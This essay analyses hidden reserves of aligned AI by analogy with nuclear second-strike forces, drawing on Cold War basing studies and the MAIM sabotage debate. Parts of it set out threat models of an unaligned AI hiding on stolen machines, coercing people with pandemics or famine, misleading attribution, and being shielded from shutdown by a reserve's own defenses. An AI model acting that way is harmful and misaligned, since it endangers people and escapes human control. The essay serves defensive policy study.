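Chips, power stations and cooling equipment are much more like warheads, because they are scarce and slow to replace. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The data centers that hold it are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. A reserve that only runs a finished model would need less hardware, but an attacker could still destroy that hardware. It therefore makes sense to count surviving sites rather than surviving copies of the model, as nuclear analysts count surviving missiles.

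### A force that has to think

A missile submarine needs to function for only a short time after the order to fire arrives, and its targets are mostly fixed. A reserve of aligned AI would have to work out what had happened, look for weaknesses in the attacker and keep changing its plans as the attacker responded. This could take months, and the reserve would be exposed the whole time. If it had a 5% chance of being lost each week, it would have only a 26% chance of lasting half a year.

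The model in a hidden reserve also has to be good enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely path to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and a small lead quickly becomes overwhelming. A model stored before the recursion might be useless against one that came out of it. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with further delays while people test discoveries and build factories. On his view, a year-old model could still do much of what people needed.

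This disagreement may matter more for a reserve than its location, because physical protection can't stop a stored model from becoming obsolete. Operators could replace the model every few months, but each replacement gives an attacker another chance to tamper with it.

Having to think also gives an AI reserve advantages over a missile force. A missile force works from a list of targets that planners drew up before the war, while the reserve can repair the flaw the attacker used, move its work to another site or abandon a plan that isn't working. It may not have to match the attacker at everything, either. Disconnecting a water plant from the network and running it by hand takes less skill than breaking into it unnoticed, so a weaker model could still help the people who run the plant.

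### Human fragility

Nuclear deterrence has depended on both sides having populations that the other could kill. An unaligned AI has no population, and the aligned AI's reserve could survive while the people it serves die. Christiano listed human fragility as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. An attacker that needs neither food nor clean air could ignore the reserve and start a pandemic, a famine or a war between states. It could also threaten to do so unless people handed over the reserve.

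Powell's formula for brinkmanship shows how much this helps the attacker. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10, backing down −10 and disaster −190, people would accept up to a 10% risk of disaster before giving way. Suppose an AI assigns the same values to winning and backing down, but values a catastrophe that kills most people at only −20, for the loss of some useful workers and equipment. It would accept a risk of up to 20/30, or 67%. People would therefore give way first in most confrontations, even if all their hidden sites were safe.

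Aligned AI could make people less vulnerable by speeding up vaccine development or detecting an outbreak sooner. Mazarr recommends a society-wide program that includes protecting critical infrastructure, training the population and preparing to operate when systems are only partly working. An attacking AI may also need people. As long as humans run the power plants, mines and chip factories, a pandemic would damage the machines the AI itself depends on, although this protection shrinks as robots take over the work.

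These replies reduce the danger, but the two sides still differ because nobody can restore a dead person from a backup. A plan that protects only chips and weights leaves people's lives exposed, and those are what the attacker can most easily threaten. To withstand such threats, people would need protected computers as well as protected stocks of food and medicine for many more people than the reserve's staff.

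### An opponent that hides too

If aligned and unaligned AI could both hide so well that neither could destroy the other, the result might be as stable as a standoff between two fleets of missile submarines. Competition would shift to slower forms, such as research and trade, in which people could use their larger share of the world's resources.

However, submarines deter an opponent because its cities can't be hidden. If the AI has no equivalent of a city, the people's hidden force would have no target. Only the AI could then make a serious threat, even though both sides' forces would be equally safe.

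Hiding also makes it hard to know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, and they ask whom a victim should punish after an attack by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. If people kept a reserve for retaliation, an unaligned AI might trick them into using it against a rival state. If they demanded strong evidence before retaliating, an AI that left ambiguous evidence would escape punishment.

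Hiding may put an AI at a serious disadvantage. On stolen machines it has slow connections and limited computing power, and any owner who notices unusual activity may expose it. A large research program or a network of factories would probably require big sites that use a lot of electricity, and people could find those. The AI would then have to choose between staying small and giving its opponents a target. But Wildeford and Delaney think that distributed computing and underground data centers might allow much more development in secret. The case for a retaliatory reserve depends heavily on how much an AI can do without large, visible sites.

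### Stability through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, a regime of mutual sabotage, in March 2025. It is based on the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. To prevent this, rivals might first covertly degrade the training of that state's models and, if that failed, launch missile strikes against its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program because it relies on preemption rather than retaliation.

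Since MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The rival might attack before the work is finished, as it might with a half-built reserve. They add that a state which hardened its projects and rejected transparency and negotiation would give its rivals ample evidence of hostile intentions. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. Both views could be right, since the incentive to attack may disappear once the protection is finished.

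Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of nuclear deterrence to seven conditions. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive to retaliate, and the retaliation is very likely to succeed. The weapons are hard to lose control of, and everyone understands all of this. AI development has no single moment that corresponds to a missile launch, and a state can advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Sabotage might fail, or only delay the project while its owner rebuilds. A state that attacked an American data center would also risk war with a nuclear power, so the threat of sabotage may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, hardens its projects and conceals its progress, but they call this risky too.

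Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had already criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). By Mazarr's account, they doubted that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also feared a "hair-trigger" balance, in which each side watched the other with near paranoia and might attack by mistake. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack.

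They also raised the problem that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it. Let *V* be the value of finishing the project and *m* the chance that sabotage succeeds. Stopping is worth nothing, while racing is worth (1 − *m*)*V*, which is positive unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 0.9, racing is worth 10. Stopping would then be the better choice only if successful sabotage imposed an extra cost of more than about 11 on top of the loss of the project.

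In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) focuses on how well rivals could observe each other's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centers, but these may be poor signs of progress if a breakthrough comes from a new algorithm. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because its makers had needed much less money and infrastructure than their American competitors. Progress might also come in bursts too quick for governments to assess, or in many laboratories at once. Spying also creates tensions, since an agent who monitors a project can steal from it.

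Intelligence services could often mistake harmless AI projects for attempts at dominance. Suppose that one of 50 large projects is a real attempt, and that an intelligence service recognizes such an attempt 90% of the time but raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless projects. On average, it will produce 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be wrong. These figures are invented, but false alarms tend to outnumber correct ones when real attempts are rare.

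Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. A state that sabotages a project before completion needs no second-strike force, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody ever learns who was responsible. They propose a recursion as one clear line that a state should not cross, but argue that deterrence can also work when the line is vague. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They answer the RAND objection by noting that a determined state would have to pay for hardening and endure increasingly severe interventions. Those burdens could supply the extra cost in the calculation above.

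Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is strongest on second strikes and attribution, since preemption needs less of both. It is weaker on Arnold's concern about intelligence. A state planning to retaliate can wait for an attack it would hardly miss, but a state planning to preempt has to judge what its rival is about to do. MAIM therefore needs better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor intelligence would endanger any race to superintelligence, and they hope AI-assisted inspections will improve it, but Arnold points out that the necessary tools don't yet exist.

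Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's personal estimates, but they suggest that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it will probably not come about.

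### When the opponent is an AI

MAIM is a theory about governments, which can receive warnings, negotiate, admit inspectors and survive the loss of a project. As in the brinkmanship models, an unaligned AI might have no way to back down, and that possibility strengthens the RAND objection. Small acts of sabotage meant as warnings may only lead the AI to conclude that people have found it and that it should move or attack.

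Part of MAIM still applies and counts against hardening, because somebody has to be able to stop a system in a large data center if its developers lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a recursion as a plausible way to lose control, one that would alarm even the developing state's allies. Thick walls, independent power and armed guards would make such a system harder to shut down. If a reserve's own model turned out to be unaligned, the reserve's defenses would likewise protect the model from people trying to stop it. A reserve therefore has to be hard for outsiders to attack and easy for its own operators to switch off, which is difficult when an attacker can impersonate or coerce the operators.

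Arnold's concern also applies to AI, where the problem is worse. Satellites can photograph a new data center, but an AI running secretly on other people's machines requires no new buildings or chips. Saboteurs may not need to know who controls a system, but they still need to know where it is running. If it is running in another country, shutting it down may look like an attack by a rival state, which would bring back the tensions that MAIM is meant to manage.

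States might be able to combine the two approaches by leaving their largest training centers open to sabotage and protecting only a small reserve of older, carefully checked models. Such a reserve could do little to help its owner win a race, but it might reduce the fear of losing one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if people believe AGI will let its owner dominate the world, their governments have a reason to start a preventive war. They add that losing would be much less frightening without that prospect, because the other nations could resist together and catch up later. Reserves that kept every state from being completely dominated would make such resistance and recovery more likely. But many chips that run models can also train them, so rivals would want proof of what the reserve was for, and providing it would require a government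 to give up some secrecy.

### Punishment or recovery

The arguments for and against a reserve apply differently depending on whether it is meant to punish an attacker or to help people recover. The table separates the arguments by purpose.

| Question | Reserve meant to punish | Reserve meant to rebuild and defend |
|---|---|---|
| Do people have to know who attacked? | Yes, or they may hit the wrong party | Not to begin repairs, though it helps them prevent another attack |
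| Does the attacker need something to lose? | Yes | No |
| Does the attacker have to know about it? | Yes | No, though knowing may discourage an attack |
| What use is it if the attack comes anyway? | It can damage the attacker, if it can find it | It keeps services running or restores them |
| Does it help if the attacker targets people? | Only if the threat of punishment deters | Yes, if it also protects food, medicine and shelter |
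| How might rival states see it? | As a weapon | As insurance, if they believe its stated purpose |

A reserve for punishment might not need any AI. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon, because governments can disconnect their command systems from outside networks. He thinks dozens of warheads could still be usable even if tiny drones blocked missile launchers. He also notes that the electromagnetic pulse from a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and data centers across a continent and set AI development back by years. In principle, then, some states already have a second-strike force against an AI that depends on large data centers.

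A retaliatory strike that disabled the power grid would also cut off the electricity on which hospitals, water systems and food deliveries depend. An AI with copies on other continents might suffer less than the people who ordered the strike. It would therefore have good reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat, and a threat it doubts won't deter it. Cutting power to particular data centers would be less destructive, but people would first have to know which ones to cut.

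A reserve for recovery can justify its cost even if it deters nobody. Recall the example in which people hold 99% of the world's resources and lose everything with probability *p*. Now let a reserve survive with probability *a* and, if it does, allow people to regain a fraction *r* of what they had. Their expected share becomes

0.99 × [1 − *p*(1 − *ar*)].

If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.77 (the earlier figure for ten similar sites) and *r* is 0.3, the expected share is about 61%, compared with 50% without a reserve. To do as much good, a reserve that could only punish would have to deter about 23% (*a* × *r*) of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

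Recent proposals for competition between states tend to emphasize recovery. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilized the Cold War and propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A related argument, published by RAND in July 2026, is that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are somewhat better at withstanding disruption. Recovery should matter more as AI incidents become worse and spread more easily. All of these proposals come from RAND, and Mueller and Mazarr had already worked together on the critique of MAIM, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

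They also assume that competition continues after the initial disruption. An unaligned AI that had disarmed people would have strong reason to prevent that competition. People trying to rebuild would have to bring new data centers online one at a time, within reach of the AI that had destroyed or taken the old ones. A reserve meant only for rebuilding could work after an accident or a single burst of destruction, but if the attacker is still active, people need a defense that can hold it off while they rebuild.

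## The nuclear record: what secure forces cost and how well they hid

Nuclear states have worked since the 1950s to build forces that can survive an attack. No enemy has launched a nuclear first strike against one, so nobody knows how well the protection would have worked. But analysts worked out in some detail what each method of protection would cost and what an enemy would have to spend to defeat it. Several hidden forces have also had to evade a real search.

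### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s the American nuclear threat depended on bombers, mainly the medium-range B-47. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, a RAND study by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), examined where the US Air Force should keep its bombers from 1956 to 1961. The existing plan spread most of the force over 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas.

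The team calculated that a single Soviet raid with 120 atomic bombs on the American bases could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers if warning came too late for them to leave. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20%. Bombers that had already moved overseas were in more danger, because five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea and would have had very little warning. A small number of bombs could destroy most of the bombers that had survived at home and then moved to these bases.

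Keeping all the bombers in the United States would have solved this problem, but it would have been very expensive. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. Extending that radius to 3,600 miles with tankers tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. Bases at a middle distance were the worst option because they combined the expense of long flights with nearly the same vulnerability to atomic attack as closer bases.

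Wohlstetter and his colleagues preferred to base the bombers in the United States and have them land overseas only to refuel. A bomber would stop near enemy territory for two or three hours, at irregular times and at any of many bases, so a Soviet raid would probably hit an empty runway. A refueling base added about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. A campaign that relied on aerial refueling would have cost more than three times as much as one that used these bases.

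They also considered defending the bombers at their bases. More radar, interceptors, blast shelters and scattered parking would raise the cost of each bomber bought by 30% but lower the cost of each bomber that survived by 35%, which means the defenses would double the share of bombers that survived (1.3 / 0.65 = 2). The money would have been well spent against the attack the team assumed, but an enemy mounting a heavier attack could match extra bases with extra bombs and overcome shelters with larger bombs. Keeping the bombers elsewhere lost much less of its effectiveness as the attack grew.

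Some of the recommendations were cheap. Blast would mostly damage parts such as control surfaces and bomb-bay doors, which bases didn't stock because they seldom wore out in peacetime. Stocking a modest supply could save weeks or months of repairs. The team also wanted bombers to leave their bases automatically when radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft, at a threshold low enough to send them off two or three times a year. This was acceptable because an order to leave was separate from an order to attack, so a false alarm would only waste fuel and interrupt the crews' sleep.

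Their best remedy worked only if the bombers had time to leave. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in a companion paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, that all the defenses planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against ballistic missiles that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade. If so, the protection would have lasted only a few years, even if the bombers and their bases stayed the same.

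### Six hurdles

Albert Wohlstetter, who led the bomber study, took its main lesson to a wider audience in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), an essay that *Foreign Affairs* also published in January 1959. He attacked the common belief that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other, and argued that deterrence depended on whether a country could still strike after the other had struck first.

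The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers could deter an enemy with 10,000 nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers stood at separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. The attacker could send 1,000 missiles at each bomber, so each missile would need only about a 1.4% chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

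Most of the bombers also could not avoid the attack by staying in the air. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional testimony that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people wrongly believed that a third of the force was always in the air and ready to fight.

In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses and destroy targets that might have shelters of their own. If a force has a 90% chance at each hurdle and the chances are independent, it succeeds 53% of the time. If jamming lowers the chance of receiving the order to 30%, overall success falls to 18%, even though the force still has a 90% chance of surviving the attack.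 Wohlstetter expected the new Polaris missile submarines to survive an attack well but have severe communication problems. Their small missiles would also carry fewer devices for getting past defenses.

Money spent on one hurdle could leave too little for the others. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers and equipment would cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while the missile that could destroy it might cost $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so a defender who relied only on buying more squadrons and bases would run out of money first.

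The same advantage, that offense was cheaper than defense, later helped make retaliation credible. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, who went on to develop the index of first-strike stability, led a study of how far the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack with defenses, shelters and strikes of its own. Kent recounts in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the study found the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and for less money. American policy then put more emphasis on a secure second strike. A force that survived was likely to do great damage, but making it survive was difficult and expensive.

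### Silos, shelters and submarines

The United States put most of its land-based missiles in underground silos, which needed no warning to work. A silo of this kind can withstand anything except a near miss by a nuclear warhead, so it protects a missile well as long as enemy missiles are inaccurate. Accuracy improves an attack very quickly. In a standard approximation, the chance that a warhead destroys a silo is

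1 − 0.5^((*R*/*CEP*)²),

where *R* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and *CEP* is the distance within which half of the warheads land. If the two distances are equal, the chance is 50%. Halving the typical miss raises it to 94%. An attacker who kept the old accuracy would need a bomb about eight times as powerful to do as well, because the destructive radius grows only with the cube root of the yield.

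By the end of the 1970s, American officials expected that a Soviet attack would soon be able to destroy most of the country's missile silos. Soule and Davison (1979), in the Congressional Budget Office paper *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, reported that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would probably be able to destroy more than 90% of the 1,054 American silo-based missiles using only part of its force. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, in a passage reproduced in the Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* (1980), said that a relatively small share of Soviet intercontinental missiles would soon put most of the silos at risk. At two warheads per silo, 211 of the largest Soviet missiles, which carried ten warheads each, would cover all 1,054. For every five silos and missiles the United States added, the Soviet Union would have to add one such missile.

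The Carter administration planned to hide a new missile, the MX, among many more shelters than it could fill. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes a basic plan with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, or 23 per missile. The Air Force would secretly move the missiles between shelters, and an enemy that didn't know where they were would have to attack every shelter.

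The plan multiplied shelters, the cheap part of the system. Soule and Davison estimated that doubling a system of 5,500 shelters would cost up to $14 billion in 1980 dollars, or about $2.5 million for each extra shelter. The addition would offset 4,500 extra Soviet warheads, at about $3.1 million per warhead. The United States could therefore afford to keep matching Soviet additions only if the Soviet Union had to pay at least a comparable amount for each warhead it added. That was uncertain, since the Soviet Union could put more and smaller warheads on missiles it already had. A system from which 1,000 American warheads survived would cost about $35 billion against 5,928 Soviet warheads and $63 billion against 23,000.

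OTA estimated that if Soviet forces kept growing as they had been, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. It would have to choose these numbers years before it knew how many warheads the Soviets had built. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, warned that without a treaty the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralize the system. A treaty could have made the shelters much cheaper. Soule and Davison put the cost at $27 billion if the Soviets accepted a limit that left them with about 3,900 warheads.

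If the government had run out of money or patience halfway through building the system, it would have paid most of the cost and gained almost no protection. Ensuring that 500 American warheads survived would have cost about $31 billion, but saving the next 500 would have cost only another $4 billion. Until there were more shelters than the enemy could attack, almost everything inside them would have been destroyed. After that, each new shelter would have saved its contents.

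The system also depended on secrecy. An enemy that learned which shelters held the missiles would need about 200 reliable warheads instead of 4,600. If it could rule out half the shelters as empty, it would need 2,300. OTA treated this concealment as a new technology and thought doubts about it might persist even after successful tests. The Air Force could double the number of warheads needed by adding a small defensive system that shot down the first warhead aimed at each missile. But it would then have to hide the defensive units too, and make them indistinguishable from missiles and decoys.

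President Reagan rejected the shelter plan in October 1981. By then it faced objections over its local effects. OTA expected very rapid population growth in small desert communities, and thought construction might make thousands of square miles of rangeland unproductive.

OTA found that keeping 100 MX missiles on alert in small submarines would cost roughly as much as the basic shelter plan and less than the larger version. The first submarine would be safe as soon as it went to sea, even before the rest of the fleet was ready. But American shipyards were already behind schedule, and the first of these submarines was unlikely to be ready before 1990. OTA also could not rule out a common-mode failure, in which an unexpected Soviet advance in submarine hunting threatened the new and existing submarines together.

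The US Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines with 16 missile tubes each. Official estimates from the mid-2020s put the cost of developing and buying them at roughly $130 billion, or about $11 billion per boat, before missiles, crews and decades of maintenance. Since some boats are always in port or under repair, keeping one more at sea requires buying more than one. Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the $35 billion shelter system would cost roughly $140 billion today, but that figure, unlike the submarine estimate, includes missiles and more than twelve years of operation.

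An attacker has to spend its money on different things to destroy submarines than to destroy silos. It can't assign a warhead to a submarine until it has found the submarine, and extra warheads hardly help it search an ocean. It has to pay for sensors, aircraft and submarines of its own, and for the research to make them good enough. Once it had a system that could reliably find one submarine, finding another might cost little more.

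| Protection | Defender's cost of adding a target | Attacker's cost of covering it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bomber bases (1958) | About $500 million per squadron over five years | Roughly a tenth as much | More or faster missiles |
| Hardened silos (about 1980) | A silo and a missile | About two warheads, or a fifth of a large missile | Better accuracy |
| Concealed shelters (1980 dollars) | About $2.5 million per empty shelter | About one warhead | Many more warheads, or a leak of locations |
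| Submarines (2020s) | About $11 billion per boat | Mostly the fixed cost of a search system | A breakthrough in detection |

### How hidden forces fared

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that the United States became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War than most scholars had assumed. The US Navy listened through microphones on the seabed and sent quiet attack submarines to follow Soviet missile submarines. A blog post by pimpale goes further, claiming secondhand that by the 1980s the United States could detect and track almost all of these missile submarines. If even a weaker version of that claim is true, a force many people regarded as safe was often exposed.

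The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines and kept many of them in guarded waters near its own coast. These measures helped, but a hider can take them only after discovering that it can be found. Submarine hunters have good reason to keep their success secret, so a hider can learn very little from a long period without signs of detection.

The 1991 Gulf War is a clearer example of mobile missiles evading attack. Iraq fired more than 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and neighboring Arab states, many of them from trucks that could drive away within minutes. Coalition aircraft controlled the air and had open desert to search, and they flew well over a thousand missions against the launchers and their support sites. The US Air Force's postwar survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. Many of the attacks had hit decoys and ordinary trucks.

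Much of the difficulty came from delay. Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometers an hour in any direction. Thirty minutes after a satellite sees it, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,960 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area is only about 55 square kilometers. The area is proportional to the square of the delay, so analyzing images faster could make a great difference even if the cameras didn't improve. Doubling the launcher's speed would make the area four times as large.

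The Soviet and Iraqi cases seem to conflict partly because the United States had much more time to study its Soviet targets. Over decades, it could learn the sounds and routines of Soviet submarines and follow them in peacetime. In Iraq, it had to find unfamiliar vehicles within minutes during a war. A reserve that stayed hidden for many years would give an attacker time to study it, as the United States studied Soviet submarines.

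Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers were eroding the two main ways to protect a nuclear force, because better guidance had largely defeated hardening and better sensors and data processing were making concealment harder. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green agreed that machine learning could in principle help states find mobile missiles and submarines, but cautioned that a disarming strike requires tracking every target in real time until weapons reach it.

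Critics of the argument about sensors also point out that hiders can use computers too. According to an analysis published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, very advanced AI will speed up the old contest between hiders and finders without ending it. AI could insert false images into a satellite feed, or direct underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. In Ukraine, both armies have already used large numbers of decoys with realistic visual, radar and heat signatures to make each other waste ammunition. These replies apply much better to concealment than to hardening, because a decoy can exploit a sensor's weaknesses, but a silo whose location is known has little defense against a more accurate warhead.

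### Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear state?

In November 2025 the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about whether AI could eliminate a country's second-strike capability. They considered three ways to do this: destroying all the country's nuclear weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles it launches in retaliation.

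Winter-Levy described how AI could hunt submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors, picking out faint signals and directing patrols of underwater drones. He thought this would be extremely hard. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and grow noisier as shipping increases, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, the attacker has to find every submarine at about the same time.

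Even a very good search system could fall short of this standard. If five submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each, it has only a 77% chance of destroying all five. To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.8% chance against each one. The attacker would also have to rely on these figures without having rehearsed the attack against the real fleet.

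Lalwani and Winter-Levy think mobile missiles on land are more exposed, because AI is already good at finding patterns in large collections of images. Defenders still have simple countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster vehicles. In a crisis they could also attack the satellites used to track them. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and don't require equally advanced AI.

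An attack on communications may be more promising. A command bunker 700 meters underground can survive most explosions, but its occupants depend on networks to reach the weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also see the systems that transmit launch orders as a possible weakness. They are unsure that AGI would break deterrence, partly because nuclear weapons are old, simple devices that no one can hack over a network. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that an attacker can't test its malware on the real command system in advance, so it would have to start a nuclear war without knowing whether the code would work.

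pimpale is much more worried. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons are at known sites, including the mobile launchers in their garrisons and the submarines in port. An attacker that struck without warning would have to search for only a handful of submarines. Missiles launched from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders might need more than 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and assumes that one country has a large lead in AI, which it would need two to five years to turn into a working capability.

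Missile defense is central to pimpale's case, and current defenses are far too weak. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success, so on average they would stop about 24 warheads. If one submarine escaped and launched 200 warheads, and each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, the defender would have to fire 11 interceptors at each warhead, or 2,200 in all, for a 97% chance of stopping them all. With seven per warhead, the chance would be only 47%. pimpale thinks AI-assisted research and manufacturing could make thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space affordable. Those numbers are not absurd for a superpower with much cheaper factories. But adding 1,800 convincing decoys to the 200 warheads would raise the requirement to 22,000 interceptors, and decoys would become cheaper too.

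The odds of disarming a major nuclear power only by finding and destroying its weapons therefore look low. A combined attack could come closer. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them, leaving 50. Sabotage of the command network then delays retaliation long enough for the attacker to find and destroy half of those, and missile defenses stop 90% of the remaining 25. On average, two or three warheads get through. No part of the attack has to be perfect, but all three have to work on the same day, and an attacker that misjudges any one of them could lose many cities.

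The two sides disagree most about timing. pimpale expects a country with better AI to develop new methods faster than its opponent can develop countermeasures. Winter-Levy also worries that if AI improves faster than governments adapt, there could be periods when a first strike looks possible. The other country would see some preparations, such as a large network of ocean sensors or thousands of interceptors, and have time to respond. Better analysis of intelligence a country already collects might leave no visible trace. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles, but the Modern War Institute sees no similar way to learn that a rival has crossed a threshold in AI.

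Even an unfounded fear of such an advance could be dangerous. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a threatened state might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. These measures would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

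### Submarines move and data centers do not

The American bomber study is a better guide to large AI sites than the experience with submarines. A data center is fixed in place, and its operators can't move thousands of racks of chips when an alarm sounds. An attacker can look for its power lines, cooling equipment and construction permits. Like a bomber base or a silo, it is protected only until the attacker has more weapons, better ones, or a way past the defenses.

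They can move the model's weights, however. This suggests an arrangement like the refueling bases, in which aligned AI runs briefly at one of many sites and then continues at another. The MX plan called for moving an expensive missile among cheap shelters, whereas a model costs almost nothing to move but needs chips and power at every site where it can run. An empty data center that looks and behaves like a working one may cost nearly as much to build.

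Existing commercial data centers might solve part of this problem, since other customers already pay for them. If an operator could run a reserve's model at any of 23 such sites, an attacker with bombs would have to hit all 23 or learn which one was in use. An AI attacker might find the site by watching the network traffic that moves the model, or use one software flaw to enter every site, and it could capture the chips instead of destroying them. Hardware small enough to travel by truck or ship could be hidden more like a mobile missile, but it would run a less capable model, or the same model more slowly.

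Attackers' inability to rehearse also protects nuclear forces much better than it would protect an AI reserve. An attacker can't practice on another country's submarines at sea, but it can buy the same chips a reserve uses, install the same software and try thousands of attacks in private. The reserve's defenders would have to keep some parts unusual or secret so that attackers remain as unsure of success as they are against a nuclear force.

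Much of the reassurance in the nuclear record depends on attackers being cautious. Winter-Levy's argument that one surviving submarine is enough depends on governments being unwilling to lose dozens of cities. An unaligned AI might accept the loss of 99% of its machines if the remaining 1% could rebuild after its opponents were gone. A single surviving site would do little to deter such an AI unless it could also prevent the rebuilding.

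## Command, secrecy and trust in a hidden reserve

A site that survives an attack is useless until someone authorized to start it can do so, and it is dangerous if anyone else can. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the nuclear form of this problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or on anyone else's order. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) adds a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. Meeting one requirement often makes another harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer from using a weapon also stops a loyal officer whose superiors are dead.

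### Locks, letters and a backup command post

The United States relied partly on the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where an ally's troops or an invading army might have seized them. The military had long resisted the locks because they might malfunction or the codes might not arrive in wartime. According to Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command was so worried that it set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile.

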